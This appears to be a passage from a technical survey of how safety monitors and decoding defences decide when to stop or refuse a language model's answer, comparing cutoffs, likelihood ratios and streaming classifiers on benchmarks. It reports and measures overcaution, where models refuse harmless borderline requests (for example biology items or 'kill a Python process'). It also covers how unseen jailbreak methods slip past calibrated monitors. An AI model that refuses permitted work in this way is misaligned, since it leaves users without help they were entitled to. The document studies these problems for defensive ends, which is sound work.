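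The verifiers that Sadhuka and colleagues used made many mistakes, with AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.70, where guessing would give 0.5. The mathematics verifier in the later study was evidently much better, since it allowed a power of over 90% on Mistral. The two harm datasets fit the same pattern. The ratio caught more with Llama Guard, which had not been trained for that task, and the cutoff caught more with the specialised verifier. Two datasets are too few to establish the pattern, but the theory predicts it.

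The amount of calibration data may also matter. Unlike a single cutoff, the ratio needs a separate regression for every step, and only half of the labelled runs can be used to fit them. Sadhuka and colleagues calibrated on 20% of each dataset, which was 1,000 runs for MATH. They report that a few hundred runs are enough, but that results vary more with 100. But their agents took only a handful of steps. If a monitor checks every token, the regression for the 300th token has 300 inputs and can be fitted only on answers at least that long.

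The two groups also measured delay differently. Schirmer and colleagues averaged it only over the bad runs that a monitor caught, while Sadhuka and colleagues appear to have averaged it over all failed runs. This choice can reverse which monitor appears faster. For example, among 100 bad runs of ten steps each, a cutoff might catch 60 at step 5, while a ratio catches the same 60 at step 5 and another 20 at step 9.

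| How delay is averaged | Cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Caught runs only | 5.0 steps | 6.0 steps |
| All bad runs, with a miss counted as ten steps | 7.0 steps | 6.8 steps |

On the red teaming data, the ratio caught more cases than the cutoff, including some difficult ones that the cutoff missed. This could account for part of the ratio's delay there. It can't explain the delay on FineHarm, where the cutoffs caught more and were also faster.

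An operator with a good safety classifier should therefore probably start with a single cutoff, which is simpler and needs no fitted regressions. The ratio is worth trying if the classifier is weak and several hundred labelled runs are available. The 1/α rule is a poor choice for an estimated ratio. Two language models provide an exact ratio, but its guarantee covers only text that the benign model wrote.

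### Adding up evidence over tokens

Li and colleagues, who built FineHarm, combine token scores in a simpler way than a likelihood ratio. Their Streaming Content Monitor stops an answer once it has flagged k tokens as harmful. With k = 1, about 84% of its alarms were correct and it caught about 99% of harmful answers. Raising k to 10 made about 98% of its alarms correct but lowered the share of harmful answers it caught to about 91%. Given the share of harmful answers in the data, the false alarm rate on harmless answers must have fallen from roughly 15% to between 1% and 2%.

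The main experiments used k = 4. The version with 1.5 billion parameters caught 98.0% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2.1% of harmless ones. The largest version stopped harmful answers after 18% of their length on average.

Unlike a log-likelihood ratio, a count of flagged tokens never goes down, so later harmless tokens can't offset a false flag, and longer answers are more likely to be stopped by mistake. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags each harmless token with a probability of 0.5%, independently of the others. Stopping at the fourth flag would then cut off about 2% of harmless 200-token answers and about 74% of harmless 1,000-token answers. The harmless answers in FineHarm average about 216 words and the harmful ones about 416, so the measured false alarm rate of 2.1% could understate the rate for long harmless answers.

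Li and colleagues also tested an ordinary 7-billion-parameter detector, made for complete answers, by having it check answers after every token. Its false alarm rate rose from 6.7% on complete answers to 36.8% on unfinished ones, even though the rule required ten flagged tokens before an alarm. Their own monitor avoided this because they trained it on individual tokens as well as whole answers.

One of their preliminary experiments is the closest in this section to the contrastive idea. To find the harmful words in an answer, they computed each token's probability under a safety-trained model and under an uncensored version of it, and labelled the token harmful if the difference reached a threshold of 0.5. They then trained the monitor on these labels and compared it with one trained on their final labels, which mark the nouns, verbs and other content words in harmful sentences.

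| Source of the token labels | Harmful answers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two models | 99.2% | 17.4% |
| Content words in harmful sentences | 98.0% | 2.1% |

The difference between the models evidently marked many tokens that also occur in harmless answers. This is weak evidence against a log ratio, because requiring a gap of 0.5 in probability excludes every rare word. In the first section's example, the harmful model made "kill" four times as probable, but this raised its probability only from 0.04 to 0.16. The experiment also used the difference to label training data and did not add it up across tokens, as a sequential test would.

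Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, use a moving average. Their method, SEAT, was designed for cases such as "How to kill a process in Linux", in which a single alarming word triggers a refusal. At each position, it multiplies the probability of each likely next token by an estimate of how unsafe that token is, and adds up the products to get a risk U. It then updates

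new average = ρ × old average + (1 − ρ) × U

With ρ = 0.8, a jump in risk from 0.1 to 0.9 at one token raises the average only from 0.1 to 0.26, and the next few ordinary tokens bring it back down. SEAT writes four drafts in parallel by default. It compares their averages with one another and with a fixed scale, and refuses only if all four look too risky at the same time.

SEAT's moving average doesn't accumulate evidence in Wald's sense, despite the word "accumulation" in the paper's title. If the risk stays at 0.3, the average settles at 0.3 however long the answer is, whereas a log-likelihood ratio that drifts steadily upward would eventually cross any boundary. SEAT therefore protects against isolated false alarms but can't detect harm that shows only as a slight, persistent rise in risk.

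Tan and colleagues measured how often four kinds of attack succeeded against Vicuna-7B, and how often it refused harmless requests that look harmful, from the XSTest and OR-Bench sets.

| Version of SEAT | Successful attacks | Refused, XSTest | Refused, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0–6% | 3% | 9% |
| No comparison between drafts | 2–10% | 41% | 65% |
| No comparison and no moving average | 0–4% | 93% | 85% |

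Comparing drafts helped on both counts, since removing the comparison led to more refusals without reducing successful attacks. The benefit of the moving average is harder to judge because Tan and colleagues kept the same refusal threshold when they removed it. Without the average, the score fluctuates more and so crosses that threshold more often. Successful attacks also became rarer, which suggests that the version without the average was partly just stricter. A fair comparison would set each version's threshold to give the same false alarm rate.

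They also give a theorem that, at an equal false alarm rate, averaging has a lower upper bound on the rate of successful attacks than checking one token at a time. The intuition is sound, because averaging reduces noise. If the risks at different positions were independent, a moving average with ρ = 0.8 would be about as noisy as a plain average of nine risks. But a lower upper bound doesn't prove that the rate itself is lower.

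Instead of adding up token scores, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, train a model to estimate from the start of an answer the probability that the finished answer will be unsafe, which is one minus V. For the training targets, they generated 16 continuations of each opening and recorded the share that a judge model labelled unsafe. The monitor takes as input the prompt and the 50 most probable tokens at each position, with their probabilities.

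The estimates were well calibrated. On one dataset with Qwen3-8B, after grouping similar predictions, they differed from the targets by an average of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 9.8 for the best existing method. Most of this improvement seems to come from the training targets. A version that read only the tokens the model had chosen did nearly as well on Qwen3-8B but was less reliable on Llama 3. Reading 20 tokens of the answer instead of 5 reduced the average squared error only from 0.0174 to 0.0157.

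After ten tokens, *ProbGuard* reduced the success rates of six attacks from 24–62% without a defence to at most 1%. The main results don't include a false alarm rate on harmless prompts. The 5.8% that Huang and colleagues report is the error rate of the judge that labelled the training data. Without the monitor's own false alarm rate, we can't say how much of the protection came from recognising harm and how much from readily stopping answers, harmful or not.

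*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park et al., 2026) shows how much a false alarm rate can depend on the choice of harmless prompts. At each position, the paper computes a margin by subtracting the average logit of typical refusal words from that of typical compliance words, so the margin is negative when refusal words have the higher average. Its rule stops an answer and replaces it with a refusal if the margin hasn't become negative within the first five tokens.

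Across four models and three attacks, the rule cut the rate of successful attacks from 39.6% to 13.1%. It stopped none of the plain harmless questions, but it stopped 46.0% of the harmless requests that Park and colleagues wrapped in the same formatting as the attacks. An extra condition on the margin before the first token reduced that second rate to 12.6%.

The plain questions passed, which under the stated rule means that their margins also became negative early, even though there was nothing to refuse. The sign of the margin therefore seems to reflect an answer's wording and format as well as the model's tendency to refuse. The rule also worked much better against some attacks than others. It cut the success rate of one attack on Mistral from 80% to zero, but had no effect on any model against an attack spread over several turns.

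Averaging the margin over more tokens did not help. With all attacks pooled, the average over the first five tokens predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.758 for the average over the whole answer. The position at which the margin first became negative did slightly better, at 0.784. As with refusing and complying models, most of the useful evidence seems to come at the start.

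### Attacks missing from the calibration data

A new attack doesn't change a calibrated threshold's false alarm rate on harmless text, but it can greatly reduce the share of harmful text the threshold catches. The same is true of a likelihood ratio test. Schirmer and colleagues also set cutoffs to limit missed detections. The measured miss rates on MATH stayed within those limits, but the guarantee covers only errors like those in the calibration set.

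The experiments with *ProbGuard* suggest how unevenly a threshold can carry over. Huang and colleagues set every monitor's threshold the same way, on ordinary data from PKU-SafeRLHF, and then tested the monitors on the six attacks. On requests from AdvBench, *ProbGuard* let through between 0% and 1% of each kind of attack. Qwen3Guard-stream, an existing monitor, let through 4% of one kind and 40% of another, and an operator could not have predicted the 40% from the calibration data.

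One response is to watch for new attacks and recalibrate when they appear. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a series of attack prompts comes from a method the operator already knows. Its monitor measures how unusual each prompt's internal representation is compared with those of prompts from each known method. It raises an alarm only if none of the known methods fits, much like a test that uses the smallest likelihood ratio over several benign models.

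In the main experiment, each series had 1,000 prompts and switched to an unknown method halfway through. The thresholds came only from known methods.

| How the monitor combines prompts | New methods detected |
|---|---|
| Evidence from the whole history | 64.8% |
| Same evidence, last ten prompts only | 37.7% |
| Average of the last ten prompts, confirmed three times in a row | 45.8% |

Accumulating evidence clearly helped here. The first and third monitors raised no false alarms in 1,835 series from a single known method, so the extra detections did not come from a looser threshold. A long memory helps across many prompts, but that advantage may not carry over to the tokens of one answer, where the evidence can run out after a few words.

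The new attack methods that escaped detection were mostly those that resembled a known one. Across eleven methods, the detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the distance to the nearest known method. Qian and colleagues also added their monitors to two existing safety filters and replayed recorded attacks on Llama 2. The share of successful attacks that the system stopped rose from 39.7% to 49.7% for one filter and from 30.4% to 40.0% for the other, assuming that sending a prompt for stricter review always prevents the harmful answer.

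These series contained only attack prompts, so a false alarm means mistaking a known attack for a new one. The experiments therefore don't measure how often the monitor would send harmless users for review.

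## Does the test reading explain over-refusal and say where to set the threshold?

A monitor that uses a likelihood ratio can refuse too often because its cutoff is too low, because harmful requests are so rare that even a good test mostly stops harmless ones, or because its benign model itself refuses harmless requests. Hypothesis testing theory distinguishes these causes and gives a formula for the cutoff. Raising the cutoff is a good remedy only for the first cause.

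### A cutoff based on costs

The Neyman-Pearson lemma leaves the choice of false alarm rate to the operator, who can base it on the cost of each kind of error. If a text has the likelihood ratio L, Bayes' rule gives

odds of harm = L × (harmful share / benign share)

where the shares are those of all the texts that the monitor sees. Intervening has a cost if the text is benign, and letting it through has a cost if it is harmful. Intervening is therefore cheaper on average when the odds of harm exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, which happens when

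L > (cost of false alarm / cost of miss) × (benign share / harmful share)

If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/100 × 999, or about 10.

At that cutoff the odds of harm are 1 to 100, so the operator knowingly stops some texts that are 99% likely to be harmless. The users who wrote them may well call this over-refusal, but the test is working as intended. They disagree with how the operator weighs letting a harmful text through against stopping a harmless one.

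Given a cutoff, the formula also shows how much worse a miss is assumed to be than a false alarm. With the same share of harmful requests, an operator who intervenes whenever L exceeds 1 is treating a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm. The cutoff of 100 that Ville's inequality gives for a false alarm rate of 1% implies that a miss is about 10 times as bad.

The next table shows how the cutoff affects the total loss in an invented example with 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. It assumes that the log-likelihood ratios follow bell curves and that the test has 95% power at a 1% false alarm rate. Each false alarm adds 1 to the loss and each miss adds 100.

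| Cutoff for L | False alarms | Harmful requests caught | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,352 | 98 | 2,600 |
| 3.9 | 999 | 95 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 515 | 92 | 1,300 |
| 100 | 83 | 80 | 2,100 |

Raising the cutoff from 1 to 10 prevents about 1,800 needless refusals and lets through about six more harmful requests, so in this case the low cutoff was the cause of the over-refusal.

The inputs are hard to estimate in practice. Letting through instructions for making a poison is much worse than letting through tips for skipping school, so a single cutoff can't be right for every topic. The share of harmful requests can also change quickly. If an organised attack raised it to 1 in 50, the best cutoff in the example would fall from 10 to about 0.5.

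A calibrated classifier makes the formula simpler because its output already accounts for the harmful share. If, as above, missing a harmful case is 100 times as bad as intervening in a harmless one, the operator should intervene when the probability of harm exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. But few classifiers are accurate enough for such a low cutoff, and the one used in value-filtered decoding was much less accurate than it would need to be.

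### Why most refusals can be wrong

Suppose a monitor has a false alarm rate of 1% and a power of 95%, and 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful. The monitor catches 95 of the harmful requests, but it also stops 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 harmless requests. About 91% of its interventions are therefore mistakes.

Most interventions can be mistakes even when the cutoff is well chosen. At the cutoff of 10, which has the lowest cost in the table, 515 of the 607 interventions are false alarms. An operator who reads through the refused conversations would therefore see mostly mistakes, but that doesn't mean the cutoff is too low. For half of all interventions to be correct at the same power, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Getting there without missing more harm takes better evidence, such as a pair of models that differ more clearly.

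Benchmarks tend to hide this problem because a large share of their prompts are harmful. On a test with 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, the same monitor would stop about 190 harmful prompts and two or three harmless ones, so nearly 99% of its interventions would be correct.

### A benign model that refuses harmless requests

So far we have assumed that the benign model describes harmless answers well. In many contrastive methods, however, the benign model is one that refuses, so a helpful answer to a harmless but alarming-sounding question can look as if it came from the harmful model.

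The following invented example gives the probability that each model begins with a helpful answer. The complying model serves as the harmful source. The refuser reacts to the word "kill" regardless of the rest of the question, while a better benign model usually recognises the harmless use.

| Request | Complying model | Refuser | L with refuser | Better benign model | L with better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
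| How to boil an egg | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| How to kill a Python process | 0.80 | 0.02 | 40 | 0.60 | 1.3 |
| How to kill a neighbour | 0.80 | 0.02 | 40 | 0.02 | 40 |

With the refuser as the benign model, a cutoff of 10 stops helpful answers to both of the last two requests, and a cutoff of 50 stops neither. No cutoff can stop one and not the other, so the operator can reduce over-refusal only by lowering the test's power. With the better benign model, the cutoff of 10 works.

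Real scores overlap less neatly than this, but the problem is the same. The drift formula for text from a third source applies here. Good answers to alarming questions resemble the complier's text more than the refuser's, so the evidence against them grows.

### What an average hides

A refuser does most of its damage to a small group of requests. Suppose that 2% of harmless prompts are borderline, meaning that they resemble harmful ones, and that the monitor stops 30% of these and 0.4% of all other harmless prompts. The overall false alarm rate is

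0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.4% ≈ 1%

An operator who had set a target of 1% would be satisfied. But about 60% of the false alarms would fall on 2% of the prompts. People who regularly ask such questions, perhaps because they work in medicine or computer security, would find the system nearly useless.

*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) gives a real example from diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. With two defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, the average refusal rate was under 1% on science, mathematics and programming questions. On the harmless prompts of XSTest, the refusal rate was 12% without a defence, and the two defences raised it by 8 and 16 percentage points.

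The affected group can also be a profession. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs for dangerous material, reports how often language models refused to assess a sequence. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37 of 100 benign items and 57 of 100 toxin stand-ins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 benign items and 71 stand-ins, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. A biologist's false alarm rate can evidently be far from the average user's.

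### Measuring the borderline group

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic attempt to measure over-refusal on borderline prompts. It contains 250 harmless questions of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings, as in a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others ask about violence in a video game or the definition of a crime. The researchers changed as few words as possible in these questions to write 200 harmful counterparts, such as a question about killing a person instead of a Python process. The counterparts are needed because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the harmless questions alone.

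Three of the researchers labelled the answers by hand. Llama 2, with its developers' original safety prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 22%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context, such as a game. GPT-4 fully refused only 6% of the harmless questions, but most of those refusals concerned private details of fictional characters. So even on a benchmark of borderline prompts, the average refusal rate can hide a group of prompts that a model refuses much more often.

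XSTest is so small that one prompt is worth 0.4 percentage points, and a two-point difference between methods is five prompts. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, generated a much larger set automatically. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each one into five borderline versions, and three other models voted on which versions were harmless. The set contains 80,000 borderline prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 harmful prompts for comparison.

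Cui and colleagues estimate that the voting models wrongly accept 16% of harmful prompts, but if 10% of the candidates are harmful, only 1.8% of the accepted prompts are. The harmful share could be higher in the hard subset, because it contains prompts that at least three leading models refused. If a harmful prompt were ten times as likely as a harmless one to be refused by that many models, the share would rise from 1.8% to about 15%. Some refusals on the hard subset may therefore be correct.

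Across 32 models, the refusal rates on harmful and borderline prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89. Most of the models, which date from 2024 or earlier, behaved as if they applied different cutoffs to similar scores. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate on the hard subset fell from 57% to 13% between its first and last tested releases, but the last release refused only 62% of the harmful prompts.

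A safety prompt made GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse about 35 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and 55 points more of the borderline ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20 and 10 points. The trade-off between extra safety and extra borderline refusals therefore differed greatly between the two models, and an operator would need to measure refusals on both kinds of prompt to see it.

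### Decoding defences on borderline prompts

SafeDecoding, whose benign side is a model trained on refusals, shows the pattern that the refuser account predicts. Zeng and colleagues found that it greatly increased refusals on XSTest, and two 2026 experiments also support this account. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B with SafeDecoding answered only 56% of the XSTest prompts it should have answered, compared with 87% under the paper's own method.

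Howard and colleagues' method doesn't need a separate benign model. It first generates the opening of the served model's most probable answer and checks whether this matches a list of typical refusals. If the opening keeps matching, the user gets that refusal. Otherwise the method discards the opening and samples an answer as usual. It was designed for high temperatures, at which models sometimes answer requests that they would normally refuse. At a temperature of 2, it preserved 98.3% of the model's normal refusals, up from 91.9%, and left at least 98.1% of the other prompts to ordinary sampling. The method adds few refusals, but it keeps any over-refusal that the served model already has.

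The other experiment gave less uniform results. In *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026) report the share of XSTest prompts each system handled wrongly. SafeDecoding raised this share from 14.0% to 25.0% for Vicuna and from 13.6% to 22.0% for Qwen3, but lowered it slightly for Llama 3, from 15.6% to 14.9%. The share includes both refused harmless prompts (false alarms) and answered harmful ones (misses), so false alarms could have risen on Llama 3 if misses fell by more.

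Forcing a model to start its answer with the first word of a refusal causes surprisingly little over-refusal. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected the first tokens of a model's refusals, most often "I", and made every answer begin with one of them, after which the model continued as usual. The next table gives the refusal rates on XSTest's harmless prompts.

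| Model | No defence | Forced first token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.2% | 42.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0% | 20.8% |

A fixed opening is the same for harmful and harmless requests, but the served model can still respond to them differently, since "I" can begin a refusal or a helpful answer. The increases on the first three models are only three to five prompts each. Gemma 2 refused 22 more prompts, so the result doesn't hold for every model.

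Borderline prompts aren't always the ones wrongly refused most often, either. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 defences, none of them contrastive, on six models. A filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability led to full refusals of 43 to 45% of ordinary user queries but only 12 to 20% of XSTest's harmless prompts, perhaps because real users write longer or untidier messages than XSTest's single, well-formed sentences. Self-Defend, in which the model examines the request before answering, did the reverse on Gemma 2, with full refusals of 15% of ordinary queries and 53% of XSTest's prompts. An operator therefore has to check which group is wrongly refused more often under a particular score.

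The measured refusal rate also depends on how researchers detect refusals. In *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), a search for standard opening phrases found refusals in 53.5% of one model's answers to harmful XSTest prompts, while a trained classifier found them in 97.5% of the same answers. Small differences in refusal rate between papers that use different detectors therefore mean very little.

### Subtracting the effect of a safety prompt

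If a refuser on the benign side causes over-refusal, weakening that refuser's influence should reduce over-refusal. When Röttger and colleagues ran Llama 2 without its original safety prompt, full refusals of harmless questions fell from 38% to 14%. They attribute the original behaviour largely to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words.

In *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for this sensitivity inside two models. They asked each model to classify sentences as safe or unsafe and estimated how much a word such as "kill" influenced the result. The influence was similar whether the sentence was about killing a person or a Python process, and adding a safety prompt increased it.

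Their method, Self-Contrastive Decoding, runs the served model with and without the safety prompt and computes

score with prompt − w × (score with prompt − score without prompt)

With w = 1 this just removes the prompt. Shi and colleagues recommend a w of 2.5, which goes further and pushes the model away from whatever the prompt made more likely. Rearranging the formula gives

steered ∝ p_without × (p_without / p_with)^1.5

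This is the contrastive rule with a γ of 1.5, but the safety-prompted model now occupies the place of the harmful one.

The table shows refusal rates, averaged over eight models, on two sets of harmless questions. Shi and colleagues built OKTest from 300 questions that contain alarming words.

| Setting | XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|
| With safety prompt | 37% | 28% |
| Without safety prompt | 21% | 14% |
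| Self-Contrastive Decoding | 5% | 7% |

Changing only the comparison removed most of the refusals, which supports the refuser account. The XSTest figures probably overstate the improvement a little, because the researchers chose w on the same questions. For Llama 2 7B, the refusal rate was 19% at a w of 2, 10% at 2.5 and 17% at 3, which suggests that the result at 2.5 was partly luck. The improvement on OKTest is smaller but still large.

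A lower cutoff for answering would also reduce refusals, so judging the method depends on how much harm it lets through. Shi and colleagues compared answers from four models with and without the method on two sets of dangerous questions and found them nearly equally harmless. That is encouraging, but the paired comparison doesn't give a missed detection rate. Without that rate, we can't tell how much of the drop in refusals came from better distinguishing dangerous questions from safe ones and how much from a general willingness to answer.

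### Refusal rates on real traffic

Anthropic has published refusal rates for classifiers that monitor a chatbot's real conversations. Their designers face the same choice of cutoff, although these classifiers don't compute a likelihood ratio between two language models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks the user's input and then estimates, after each token of the answer, how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. It stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The training examples come from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

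An early version, tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, reduced the success rate of a set of attacks from 86% to under 5%. It raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a net increase of 19 refusals. The two versions differed in much more than the threshold. For example, the later one had a far broader list of permitted content.

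Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds much as the Neyman-Pearson lemma would suggest, by catching as many attacks as possible while keeping the false alarm rate under a limit. But they set a separate limit for each of three groups. The rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench. On single WildChat questions, the rate itself could be at most 5%. Separate limits prevent a low rate on everyday conversations from hiding a very high one on borderline prompts.

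They protect only the groups that the designers include. The refusal rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark, and 26% on graduate-level ones from GPQA. A chemist would have seen far more refusals than the average user, for whom the rate rose by 0.38 percentage points.

The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a month-long trial that began in December 2025. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as a refusal rate on harmless queries, and as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%. In the paper, however, the figure is the share of all queries flagged, so it includes any harmful queries that were flagged. The comparison with 0.38% also exaggerates the effect of the new design, because a system of the earlier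 type had a refusal rate of 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues measured it on production traffic.

The rarity of harmful queries still matters at these flag rates. At 0.05%, the classifier flags 500 queries in a million. If fewer than 250 in that million are harmful, more than half of the flags must be false alarms, however good the classifier is.

The new design makes some false alarms less harmful. A small detector checks every conversation by reading the model's internal state and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system refuses only if the combined score is high enough. A false alarm from the small detector uses a little extra computing, and the user never notices. If that is a hundredth as bad as a needless refusal, the formula for the threshold lowers the detector's cutoff by a factor of about 100. The operator can then catch more harm at the first stage without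 refusing more people.

### The same question from different people

An objection to all these error rates is that harmfulness depends on who is asking and why. Cui and colleagues repeat an example from OpenAI in which the owner of a small shop asks about common shoplifting methods to look out for. A shoplifter could send the same message. If H0 is that the user means no harm, the text doesn't determine whether H0 is true, so no test of the text can be right about every user.

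The likelihood ratio can still compare how common the message is in each group. Suppose 50 people send it to prevent theft for every one who plans to steal. By the cost formula, refusing makes sense only if helping one thief is more than 50 times as bad as turning away one honest shopkeeper. Helping a thief with widely known tricks surely isn't that bad, so the model should answer. For detailed instructions on making a nerve agent, the same odds could justify a refusal, even though nearly everyone who asked would be innocent.

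An operator can also change the hypotheses so that, under H0, the answer complies with a written policy, such as Anthropic's constitution. The text and its context then largely settle which hypothesis is true, and the false alarm rate measures how often the system departs from the policy. *CourtGuard* (2026) discusses relabeling XSTest's prompts under the moderation policies of OpenAI and MLCommons, an industry consortium. It predicts that few labels would change and that most disagreements would be over sensitive prompts, such as those about whether personal information is public or private.

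The error rates are meaningful only relative to the policy. If a policy forbids all questions about shoplifting, refusing a shopkeeper who asks about it counts as a correct detection. The system could then have a false alarm rate of zero and still refuse many people it should help. No cutoff would fix this, so the operator would have to change the policy.
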